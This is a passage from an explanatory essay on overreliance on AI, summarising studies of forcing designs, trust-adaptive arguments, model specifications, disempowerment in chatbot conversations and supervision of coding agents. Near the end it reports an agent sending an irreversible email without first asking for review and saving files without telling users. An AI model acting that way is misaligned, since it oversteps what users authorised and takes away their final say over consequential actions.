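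Users may therefore learn little by testing a model on questions similar to their own. Among the top 12 models, when a model made any mistakes in a set, they were usually all on one of the set's four questions. A user who tried only the other three would have concluded that the model could do the task. Asking a second model is not always a good check either. In one set about positions in space, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same question, but the models rarely failed on the other three.

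The models also did badly on different tasks than people did. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between people's accuracy and the models' accuracy. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models.

Because of this reversal, a chatbot's errors on easy tasks are a bad guide to how well it does hard ones. A user who sees it miscount the mugs may stop trusting its logic, even though it is probably better at logic than she is. She would also be wrong to assume that it can count mugs because it can solve a difficult logic problem.

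Few of the wrong answers came with a warning. A model used as a judge found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% of those from Google's, and 7% of those from OpenAI's. The researchers did not look for doubt in right answers, so these figures do not show whether a hedged answer is more likely to be wrong. In 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is easy to miss.

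The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are less useful for judging how models handle a contract in plain text. The best models still compare well with people. Individual people working without tools correctly answered 91% of the original questions, one from each set, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three out of four people could answer.

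### When errors are rare

A highly accurate AI weakens control in a different way, by giving people little reason to check. If a chatbot's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the expected gain from checking also falls to a tenth, so by the checking rule many checks are no longer worth the effort. The user also gets less practice at spotting mistakes. If she asks 20 questions a week and 1% of the answers are wrong, she meets a mistake about once every five weeks. If she catches one in five of them, that is about one every six months.

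*Making Automation Work* discusses this "automation paradox" in connection with a Metro train accident. It quotes John D. Lee, co-author of the 2004 work on trust, as saying that better automation makes it "more difficult to guard against these catastrophic failures". As systems improve, operators tend to stop paying attention. Accidents may become less likely but are often more severe.

People may also lose the skill they need to notice mistakes. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at diagnosis without it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that generative AI reduced the time students spent on maths problems and how much they learned from them. The paper attributes this to cognitive surrender, and argues that calculators had no such effect because students still did the reasoning themselves. It infers this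 explanation from a pattern across many students, without directly observing how they reasoned.

Even so, people may get better results from an accurate AI that they supervise badly than from a weaker one that they supervise well. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of mistakes when they are common but only 20% when they are rare, and wrongly overrules 1% of right answers in both cases. Over 1,000 answers, this would happen:

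| | AI is wrong 10% of the time | AI is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes the AI makes | 100 | 10 |
| Mistakes she corrects | 80 | 2 |
| Mistakes she misses | 20 | 8 |
| Right answers she spoils | 9 | about 10 |
| Wrong answers at the end | 29 | about 18 |

She contributes much less with the better AI but ends up with fewer wrong answers. She would do better still by accepting everything it wrote, which would leave only 10 wrong answers. Deferring is the best policy unless the mistakes she could catch are much more harmful than the ones she would introduce. For example, if one of the two mistakes she corrects would have bankrupted her, reviewing the answers was worthwhile even though she spoiled ten right ones.

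To choose this policy for good reasons, she needs to know the AI is wrong only 1% of the time on questions like hers. Even if she found no mistakes, she would have to check about 300 answers to be 95% confident that the error rate was at most 1%. Few users will do this, so most will have to rely on someone else's tests, which may not include the kind of question they ask.

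## Workflows, interfaces and model behaviour that leave the decision with the user

Few users can test an AI on hundreds of questions before they rely on it, so designers have tried to build some of the checking into the product. Bonuses and immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers, but ordinary users seldom get either. A product can make people answer before they see the AI's answer, delay that answer, show arguments for or against it, or let people adjust it. Developers can also train a model to leave decisions to its users. Some of these measures change how often people follow an AI without changing how much they trust it, and some may only make people feel more in control.

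### Making people think before they see the answer

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions with AI advice. A cognitive forcing function interrupts a quick judgement at the moment of decision. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals sometimes have doctors use a checklist or pause before making a diagnosis. In the first version, participants answered before they saw the AI's suggestion. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds for it, and in the third, it was hidden until they clicked a button.

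The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. From a list of about ten ingredients, they picked the one with the most carbohydrate, then chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient. For comparison, some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away, and others had no AI.

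The forcing designs reduced overreliance. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion straight away agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with a forcing design. Agreement on the whole decision, including the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance.

The table shows where the designs improved accuracy in picking the ingredient and where they reduced it. The last row is an estimate based on the other two rows, given that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

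| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

People using a forcing design did much better on the questions the AI got wrong and slightly worse on those it got right, so they were somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. But overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Such a design is worth having if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than rejecting a right one.

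Even with a forcing design, people were right on only 27% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 49% for people working without the AI. Some of the people with a forcing design had given their own answer before they saw the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three designs, so if the people who answered first were typical, they abandoned nearly half of the right answers they had first given.

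Participants rated their trust at 3.91 out of 5 when the suggestion appeared immediately and 3.72 with a forcing design, a difference that was not statistically significant. They found the forcing designs more complex. Participants who trusted and liked a system more also tended to do worse when its AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings might pick the one that produced more overreliance.

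The paper concludes that the designs mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the questions the AI got wrong, these people went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole decision, while the others went from 3% to 6%. But the others improved almost as much at picking the ingredient, from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

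### When answering first increased overreliance

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) found that a two-step workflow, in which people answer before seeing the AI's prediction, increased overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read about the grades, family background and debts of 15 students, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the 15. About half of the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest made their own first. In each group, about half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction.

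Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction got 67% of their initial answers right. Final accuracy across the experiment was 73%, the same as the AI's, so participants would have done just as well on average by copying it.

The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step workflow, where people answered before seeing the AI's prediction. If someone had a 40% chance of accepting a wrong prediction when they saw it immediately, answering first would raise that chance to about 51%. The explanations made no significant difference to overreliance. However, the AI made only four mistakes, about the same four students for every participant, so something peculiar to those students could have influenced the result.

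The two experiments differed in how easily people could spot the AI's mistakes. Someone who noticed the rice on a plate could see that the AI had missed it. But nothing in a student's record shows for certain whether she will graduate, so a participant who disagreed with the AI's prediction had only a hunch to rely on.

A first answer also had less chance of protecting people with two options than it did with ten ingredients to choose from. With only two, anyone who misjudges a student whom the AI also misjudges has already given the AI's answer. If participants were right about two-thirds of these students, a third of their first answers would have matched the AI's mistakes before they saw its advice. Both papers count such matches as overreliance, although Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would leave them out. The number of options cannot explain why the two-step workflow did worse than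 the one-step workflow, since it affects both.

The earlier result is also weaker evidence for two-step workflows than it may seem, because Buçinca and colleagues reached it by combining all three forcing designs. Spillner and colleagues tested only the two-step workflow.

Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a first answer were more open to the AI's answer. People in the two-step workflow took about ten seconds longer per student. They may have discovered how hard the task was, much as Liang and colleagues' students asked for more help after practising on hard displays. It is sensible for people who have just found out how unsure they are to rely more on an AI that is usually right, but they will also accept more of its mistakes.

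Other studies that Spillner and colleagues cite also have mixed results. Veterinary radiologists who answered first were less likely to agree with an AI. In another experiment, a two-step workflow improved people's performance more than an explanation did. Spillner and colleagues suggest that such improvements may occur because people follow a more accurate AI more often. Answering first may therefore not reduce reliance on AI in a new task.

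The workflow changed overreliance but had no overall effect on trust ratings. Trust had a correlation of 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, accounting for about 6% of the variation in each. Trust was higher with explanations than without them when people answered first (3.34 versus 3.20 out of 5), and lower when they did not (3.09 versus 3.25).

Spillner and colleagues conclude that researchers should use two-step workflows to study how people's judgement complements an AI's, while products might do better to show the advice at once. That makes sense if the only aim is to avoid following wrong advice. But a staff member who has to tell a student why they got no extra support needs her own view, and a two-step workflow gives her a chance to form one. She can still click through the first step without judging anything, as people can with AI agents' approval prompts.

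### Help that depends on how much people trust the AI

A forcing design treats users the same whether they believe everything the AI writes or nothing. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, instead adapted the help to how much the user trusted the AI at each moment. For each of 30 questions, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some participants were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from symptoms. Each version of the experiment had 20 or 30 people.

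The researchers first checked whether trust predicted what people did on the next question when they disagreed with the AI. Doctors switched to 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

Srinivasan and Thomason report correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust and the switch rate, far above Patton's average of 0.15. Much of the difference may arise because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped decisions by trust rating and correlated the ratings with each group's average switch rate, which removes most of the variation between individual decisions. If the switch rate rose steadily from 20% at a trust of 0 to 70% at a trust of 10, with equally many decisions at each of the 11 levels, trust would have a correlation of 1 with the average switch rates but only about 0.32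 with individual decisions. Trust can therefore predict a group's average behaviour well even when it is a poor predictor of what one person will do next.

When a user's trust fell below 5, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. Users then rejected 13% to 31% less of the right advice, depending on the task, and their final answers were 10% to 19% more accurate. When trust rose above 8, the AI added reasons why its answer might be wrong. Users then accepted 10% to 23% less of the wrong advice, and accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only questions on which trust was low or high and the user at first disagreed with the AI.

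The researchers then repeated the test on science questions with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each group:

| | No added arguments | Arguments adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Both error rates added together, when trust was low or high | 83.5% | 68.2% |

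The last row works like the sum of Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, except that lower is better. Someone who switched at random would score 100%. The fall from 83.5% to 68.2% suggests that the arguments improved people's judgement as well as changing how often they followed the AI.

The comparison has two weaknesses, however. An argument on one question can change how much a person trusts the AI on the next, so the two groups may have reached low or high trust at different points and for different reasons. The groups were also small.

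When people's trust in the AI was high, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds after seeing its answer before they could decide, and this reduced overreliance. When trust was low, they showed the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the answer, which made no clear difference. The message was untrue, since the AI did no extra thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had used a similar message, about an AI processing the image, for their 30-second wait. A product that uses such a message to influence users gives them a false reason to change their minds, which is hard to reconcile with respect for their agency.

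### Whether adapting to trust respects agency

An AI that adapts to trust chooses its arguments according to how much the user trusts it. Two designers could ask about the same clause and get the same answer, but the suspicious one would read only the arguments for it, while the trusting one would also read the arguments against it. Giving users arguments still seems more respectful than inventing a delay, because they can weigh the arguments and decide either way. Each designer might be better informed than before, but neither would know that the chatbot had selected the arguments to move her in a particular direction.

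High trust can also be justified. A designer who has compared a chatbot's work with a lawyer's and found it excellent has good reason to trust it, and giving her reasons to doubt it might lead her to reject correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest that later systems could respond to whether trust matches the AI's performance, instead of to trust alone.

They also reject any use of their method to manipulate people, and encourage developers to tell users that the AI is modelling their trust. Telling users would remove the secrecy, but they might then discount or resent the AI's arguments. It might be better to let users choose the policy. The designer could ask her chatbot to argue the other side whenever she has accepted ten suggestions in a row, so that she decides in advance how she will be challenged.

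For now, such a system would have to ask people how much they trust it. Srinivasan and Thomason tested five ways of estimating trust from the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimate correlated at 0.51 with people's ratings, and none reliably identified when trust was low or high. A chatbot that acted on these estimates would often argue against its own answers to a user who already doubted them.

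### Explanations and confidence figures

Srinivasan and Thomason also tested showing everyone the same explanation every time, which might avoid the problem of selecting arguments. They used explanations written by GPT-4o. Doctors who always saw a supporting explanation became less accurate. In one version of the science task, people with low trust rejected more correct advice when explanations always appeared. The researchers suspect that these participants had seen so many convincing explanations of wrong answers that they stopped believing any of them.

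This fits with Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, in which an explanation helped only when it made checking easier. A few fluent sentences in favour of a diagnosis take time to read and don't make it much easier to check.

Confidence figures are quicker to read, but they help only if they are accurate. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure, and found no significant improvement over showing an explanation alone. In some of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, the AI was deliberately overconfident. Under their formula, an answer given with 95% confidence had, on average, an 80% chance of being right. A user who was 85% sure of her own answer should have kept it, but the 95% figure gave her a reason to switch.

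Chatbots usually express doubt in words, if at all, and most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined came with no such warning. A user who checks only the answers that carry a warning will therefore miss most mistakes of this kind.

### Adjusting the AI's answer

Another way to involve people is to let them change the result. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, participants were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Those who could make adjustments were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm was better than they were.

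Letting people make small adjustments to an algorithm's predictions may give them very little control over decisions. Suppose an algorithm predicts that an applicant will score 60 out of 100, an admissions officer thinks she will score 80, and he may change the prediction by up to two points. He can raise it to 62, a tenth of the way to his own estimate. If the university admits everyone above a fixed score, and predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100, he can change the outcome only for applicants within two points of the cut-off, about 4% of the total. The algorithm determines the outcome for the other 96%, even if he adjusts every prediction and feels that he has had a say in each decision.

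For those 4%, the officer's control is real, and he may also have been free to reject the algorithm altogether. The limit can also improve accuracy, since it prevents him from replacing a good forecast with a much worse one. But people cared so little about how far they could adjust that the appeal seems to lie in having some say at all. An employer could exploit this by letting staff make small adjustments so that they accept a system they would otherwise want to question.

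Chatbot users can usually edit a draft as much as they like. The designer can rewrite every word of a suggested clause, so only her own understanding limits her control. If she replaces two phrases because they sound stiff, the clause may feel like hers even though she has never considered whether it protects her. Researchers could test whether editing gives people control by planting a substantive mistake in a draft and checking whether people who edit it are more likely to notice the mistake than people who don't.

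### What developers want their models to do

A chatbot's behaviour also affects how much of the decision it leaves to the user. It can tell the user what to do, or it can set out the options and ask what matters to her. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how their models should handle this.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Human agency is one of the revised Spec's five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". OpenAI also added a default on supporting agency, which is a starting point for the model's behaviour and not a fixed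 limit.

Difficult cases arise when a model predicts that a user will regret her choice. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's passage on someone who is about to send an angry email. The model may point out consequences she has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI writes that a model that privately decides what people really want is "substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse".

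If the designer asks for a clause that waives her late fees, the model should therefore mention the client who once paid her four months late, if it knows about him. If she still wants the clause, the model should write it, which leaves the decision with her even though she may choose badly.

OpenAI justifies this approach partly by the limits of its own authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if models chose which instructions to follow based on the company's view of what is good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions very broadly. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced an earlier version of the spec, already said that models should help people make their own decisions and warned about steering users with an agenda.

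Mowshowitz objects that the five values often conflict, and that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what a model should do when the choice is hard. The values conflict, for example, when a user writes "Just tell me which contract to sign." Naming one would be faithful to her intent, but supporting her agency may mean explaining the choice, which she has just asked the model not to do. A sensible reply might name a contract and add the one fact most likely to change her mind, but another model could reasonably balance the two values differently.

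Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue more. Under the constitution, Claude may voice concerns about a user's plans but should respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It should also encourage independent thinking and be wary of promoting its own views.

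Under the constitution, reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. If they have said they want to become a better programmer, Claude should help them learn. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to.

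This test allows for the many cases in which handing over a task is sensible, but it may fail when reliance has changed the person reflecting. A designer who has let a chatbot read her contracts for three years may endorse the arrangement because she no longer remembers what she used to notice. She might have answered differently before the habit formed. *Situating Vulnerability* raised the same problem about users who are satisfied after gradually outsourcing their judgement.

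### Testing whether models support agency

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but a model may behave differently. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has admitted its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues developed in 2025, tests whether a model asks clarifying questions, avoids manipulating the user's values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and maintains social boundaries. Language models write and check the simulated users' messages, and a language model also grades the replies. Researchers can therefore test many situations cheaply, but the grader may miss the same problems as the models it grades.

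Sturgeon and colleagues found low to moderate support for agency, with large differences between developers and between behaviours. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but least on avoiding value manipulation. A single score would have hidden that weakness. A user who wants help thinking through a moral decision may care more about value manipulation than about the other five behaviours combined.

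Support for agency also did not consistently increase as models became more capable or better at following instructions, so developers can't assume that general progress will improve it. The results predate both the January constitution and the October Spec, and therefore don't show whether either document has helped.

The test evaluates what models write to simulated users. A model could score well by advising the designer to read the late-payment clause herself before signing, but she could still sign without reading it.

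## Keeping control in everyday use of chatbots and agents

Surveys, company records and a few recent studies give some idea of whether real people check what a chatbot writes, something simulated users cannot show. They cover chatbots, which mostly give advice, and agents, which carry out tasks for a user, such as sending an email or changing a program.

### Heavy use and stated distrust

Many software developers use AI every day but say they don't trust it. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 79% of respondents to the company's 2025 developer survey used AI tools, and almost half of all respondents used them daily. In the same survey, 46% distrusted the accuracy of these tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

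In the latest survey, Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much people trusted "the output from AI tools or AI agents" in their work, and offered new answers:

| Answer | Share of 14,304 respondents |
|---|---|
| "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" | 48.0% |
| "I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions" | 16.3% |
| "I trust it for low-risk work tasks only" | 16.3% |
| "I do not trust it for most work tasks" | 12.3% |
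| "I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions" | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or does not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and calls the total, 87%, a huge increase from 31% the year before. But much of the increase may come from the new answer options. A programmer who uses AI code only after testing it might have said in 2025 that she distrusted its accuracy, or chosen a neutral answer. In 2026 she would probably say that she trusts output she can easily verify, which counts towards the 87%.

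That answer depends more on how easy the output is to check than on how good the AI is. It also doesn't show whether people avoid using hard-to-check output or accept it unchecked.

People who distrust an AI and check its work are not overrelying on it. Suppose an agent makes 100 changes to a program, and 10 of them contain mistakes. A programmer who distrusts the agent tests every change, finds nine of the mistakes and keeps the other 91 changes. A colleague who trusts the agent keeps all 100 without testing them. Both use AI heavily, but the first ends up with one mistake and the second with ten. A survey can't show how many of the people who report distrust check the AI's work as the first programmer does.

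Developers report using AI in ways that suggest some caution. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents did so daily. Respondents used AI mainly to write code in areas they knew (67%) and to find bugs (61%), while only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Daws (2026), in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually*, reports that developers still use manual checks to control what reaches live systems. People are better at spotting mistakes in code they know, but developers may also use AI on familiar code because that is what most of them work on.

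Checking is not always easy, even for developers. In the 2025 survey, 66% complained about AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", which are harder to spot than crude failures. The respondents were volunteers, and according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), frequent users of Stack Overflow's website are more likely to see the survey, so the results may not represent developers in general.

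Many people outside software also have doubts about AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, though people can be concerned about AI without distrusting it. A majority also wanted more control over how AI affects them.

### Signs of lost agency in real conversations

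Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband can't test the advice the way a programmer can test code by running it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that chatbot conversations might weaken people's control over their beliefs and choices. They used a privacy-preserving method to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude.

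The researchers did not try to count people who had lost control. They measured what they call "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads a user to form a distorted picture of reality, make a value judgement that is not authentically her own, or act against her own values. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* gives the rates at which conversations showed severe potential of each kind. The examples here are invented:

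| What the conversation might distort | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| The user's picture of reality | A chatbot confirms the designer's theory that a client who pays late is plotting to ruin her | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Her value judgements | It tells her that loyalty to old clients is a weakness, and she adopts this view as her own | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Her actions | It writes a letter that breaks off a long friendship, and she sends it although it goes against what she values | About 1 in 6,000 |

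Milder cases were much more common, but severe ones could still affect many people, as BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* notes. At a rate of 1 in 1,300, about 770 in a million conversations would carry a severe risk of distorting someone's picture of reality.

*Who's in Charge?* reports substantially higher rates of risk in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. The conversations most often involved people who repeatedly asked Claude for guidance on emotionally charged decisions. These users had gone looking to be told what to do, and were not simply following advice that a product had pushed on them.

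*Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* found that users tended to rate these conversations favourably at the time, but poorly when they appeared to have acted on what Claude wrote. This suggests that satisfaction in the moment is a bad guide to whether advice has served someone well. However, a user whose difficult conversation with her husband went fine may have no reason to return to the chatbot to say so. If people are more likely to return when things go wrong, the ratings will make acting on the advice look worse than it was.

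Such rare events are also hard to count accurately. A study of 1.5 million conversations has to rely on automated classification. A rate of 1 in 1,300 implies about 1,150 conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in every 2,600, false alarms would make up half of that total. It could also miss real cases, which would make the measured rate too low.

A transcript shows what a user and a chatbot wrote, but not what the user did next. The designer might ask for an angry letter, show it to a friend and throw it away, or she might send it without telling the chatbot. To know whether a decision went against her values, a researcher would need to know what she valued before the conversation, and she may not have written that down. Even if she later wrote "I should have listened to my own instincts", that would show only that she regretted the decision, because people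 also regret decisions they make independently.

The researchers found that potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time. Claude's behaviour may have changed, or people may have started bringing it more personal problems. Outsiders cannot easily investigate the cause, because Anthropic holds the conversations. In a post about opening its data to other researchers, Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' studies often answer the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers.

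### When the AI acts

A chatbot's draft letter reaches the client only if the designer sends it. If she asks an agent with access to her email to "sort out the late payment", it may send the client a letter before she has read it. With an agent, she therefore has to judge whether it should write to this client at all, as well as whether the wording is right.

Relying on an agent means deciding which tasks to hand over, which actions to approve, how closely to watch and when to interrupt. Measures like the switch rate don't fit this kind of reliance well, because the designer may never have formed a first answer for the agent to change.

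A user can check an agent's work before, while or after it acts. Checking afterwards may be enough if the agent is rearranging files and keeps a backup, but the user has to check a letter before the agent sends it.

Long tasks are hard to check, both along the way and at the end. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 60% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Spending a minute checking each step would take the designer 50 minutes, perhaps as long as doing the job herself, and 99 out of 100 checks would find nothing wrong. She could check only the final result, but a mistake in the third step may be hard to see there. The length of the task and the quality of the agent therefore both encourage her to hand over the whole job without checking it.

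### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's data on Claude Code, an agent for programming, show how people's supervision changes with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that experienced users tend to stop reviewing each action and let the agent run, stepping in only when needed. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. By the time people have used it for 750 sessions, that figure is over 40%, according to Blockchain News. But they also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

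The two changes may go together. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Experienced users may therefore have switched from controlling the agent through approvals to controlling it through interruptions.

But some of the evidence for this is weak. The Decoder interprets the same data as showing that experienced users do not intervene much more often, since the rise is only four percentage points. Experienced users may also give the agent more ambitious tasks, which take longer. If they interrupted just as often per minute but their turns lasted twice as long, the share of turns they interrupted would nearly double even if they were no more vigilant. People who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

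Anthropic sees the increasing independence users give Claude Code as a sign of growing trust. But the product originally asked for approval of every action by default. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that some of the change may reflect users adjusting the settings to suit their preferences. Users can turn off approval prompts because they trust the agent or because they find the prompts annoying.

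Having to approve every action does not guarantee control either. Claude Code users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. This suggests that users can start approving out of habit, though most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands that a careful user would approve too. A user who approves 970 of 1,000 requests might have rejected the 30 harmful ones or 30 harmless ones. Like the agreement rate in the advice experiments, the approval rate doesn't show whether people can tell good actions from bad.

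Fewer approvals could give a user more control if she examines serious actions more closely. If an agent asks permission 200 times a day and each request takes her ten seconds, she spends 33 minutes on approvals. In about the same time, she could examine the ten most serious actions, such as deleting files or contacting other people, for three minutes each. This works only if someone has correctly identified those ten actions in advance and she uses the time she saves to examine them.

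Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets Claude Code work for longer without stopping for approval, the default on several of its plans. The company reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. It also has a commercial reason to prefer this mode, because users get more done with less effort. Users on these plans previously had to choose to have fewer approval requests but now get them by default, so future data on how many people let the agent run will be weaker evidence of what they have decided.

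### Which tasks people want to keep

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI about everyday tasks that an agent might do for them. The 45 scenarios covered nine areas of life, with five in each, and each participant rated one scenario from each area. Participants imagined an AI that could do the whole task, and answered the question "how much of the task would you want it to do?" They chose the entire task in 15% of cases and none of it in 16%, with most answers in between.

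On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it), people were most willing to hand over travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) to AI, and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support (1.51). Workplace tasks averaged 1.96. Wheeler and colleagues also describe a study by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 US occupations. Workers in that study most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary.

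People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI more. With other factors held constant, a one-point rise in trust on a five-point scale went with a rise of about half a point in how much of the task they wanted the AI to do. Patton found a much weaker link between trust and behaviour, but Wheeler and colleagues compared two answers to the same questionnaire about imaginary agents. People may behave differently when a real agent has their password and a deadline is approaching.

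Some people wanted to keep a task for the sake of doing it. Those who worried that automation would make their lives less exciting or fulfilling preferred to delegate slightly less. For example, someone who enjoys planning holidays might not want an agent to do it, even if she thinks the agent would plan better ones. The experiments on advice mostly don't account for this motive, because they measure people's decisions by whether the answers were right.

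Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want an agent to do much of the work while they keep the final say over important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to find an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" it. But only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit right to review, approve or override what the AI did. People asked for help or collaboration in 66.2% of the answers and asked the AI to carry out the task in 48.0% (an answer could do both). The question was about how the AI should do the task, so some people may have taken their final say for granted, but these answers are weak evidence that most people would insist on it.

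### Regret after an agent acts

People may care more about approving an agent's actions once they have seen it act without approval. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. None had used it before. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how successful the agent was, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

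| Task | Privacy risk | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days of work | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
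| Check which assignment file to submit | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent less with the email and were far keener for it to ask first, although the researchers had rated the assignment as higher-stakes. For the assignment, the agent only identified a file, which the student could check before submitting anything. But the agent sent the email itself, which can't be undone, and all 20 students mentioned that it hadn't asked first.

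Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret that the agent did more than they would have authorised, even if it did the job well. People can agree to an agent sending an email without agreeing to the particular email it sends. In this case the task was to write and send an email, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text and make any changes.

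The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, which could explain some of the fall in trust. No group saw a preview before the agent sent the email, so the study can't show how much a preview would have helped. The researchers acknowledge that the email and the assignment differed in several ways, including whether another person would see the result. The documents were also made up and the email account was only for testing, so students had little to lose.

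Even so, the students' ratings differed by task, so a single question about trust in "AI agents" would reveal little. They were fairly relaxed about letting the same agent compare internships, where they could ignore its recommendation, but less relaxed about files. Eight of the 20 were surprised that it had saved a schedule to their folder without telling them, although the task was harmless and easy to undo.

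The students wanted to approve important actions before they were taken. Claude Code's users were asked to approve every action, and they almost always did. Users might pay more attention to a request that appears only before an email is sent than to one that appears before every command, but the study did not test this.

### Finished work that people don't understand

Approving individual actions may matter less when someone hands over a whole piece of work. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company do a data-science task with a programming agent. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company and to explain their method in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and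 text.

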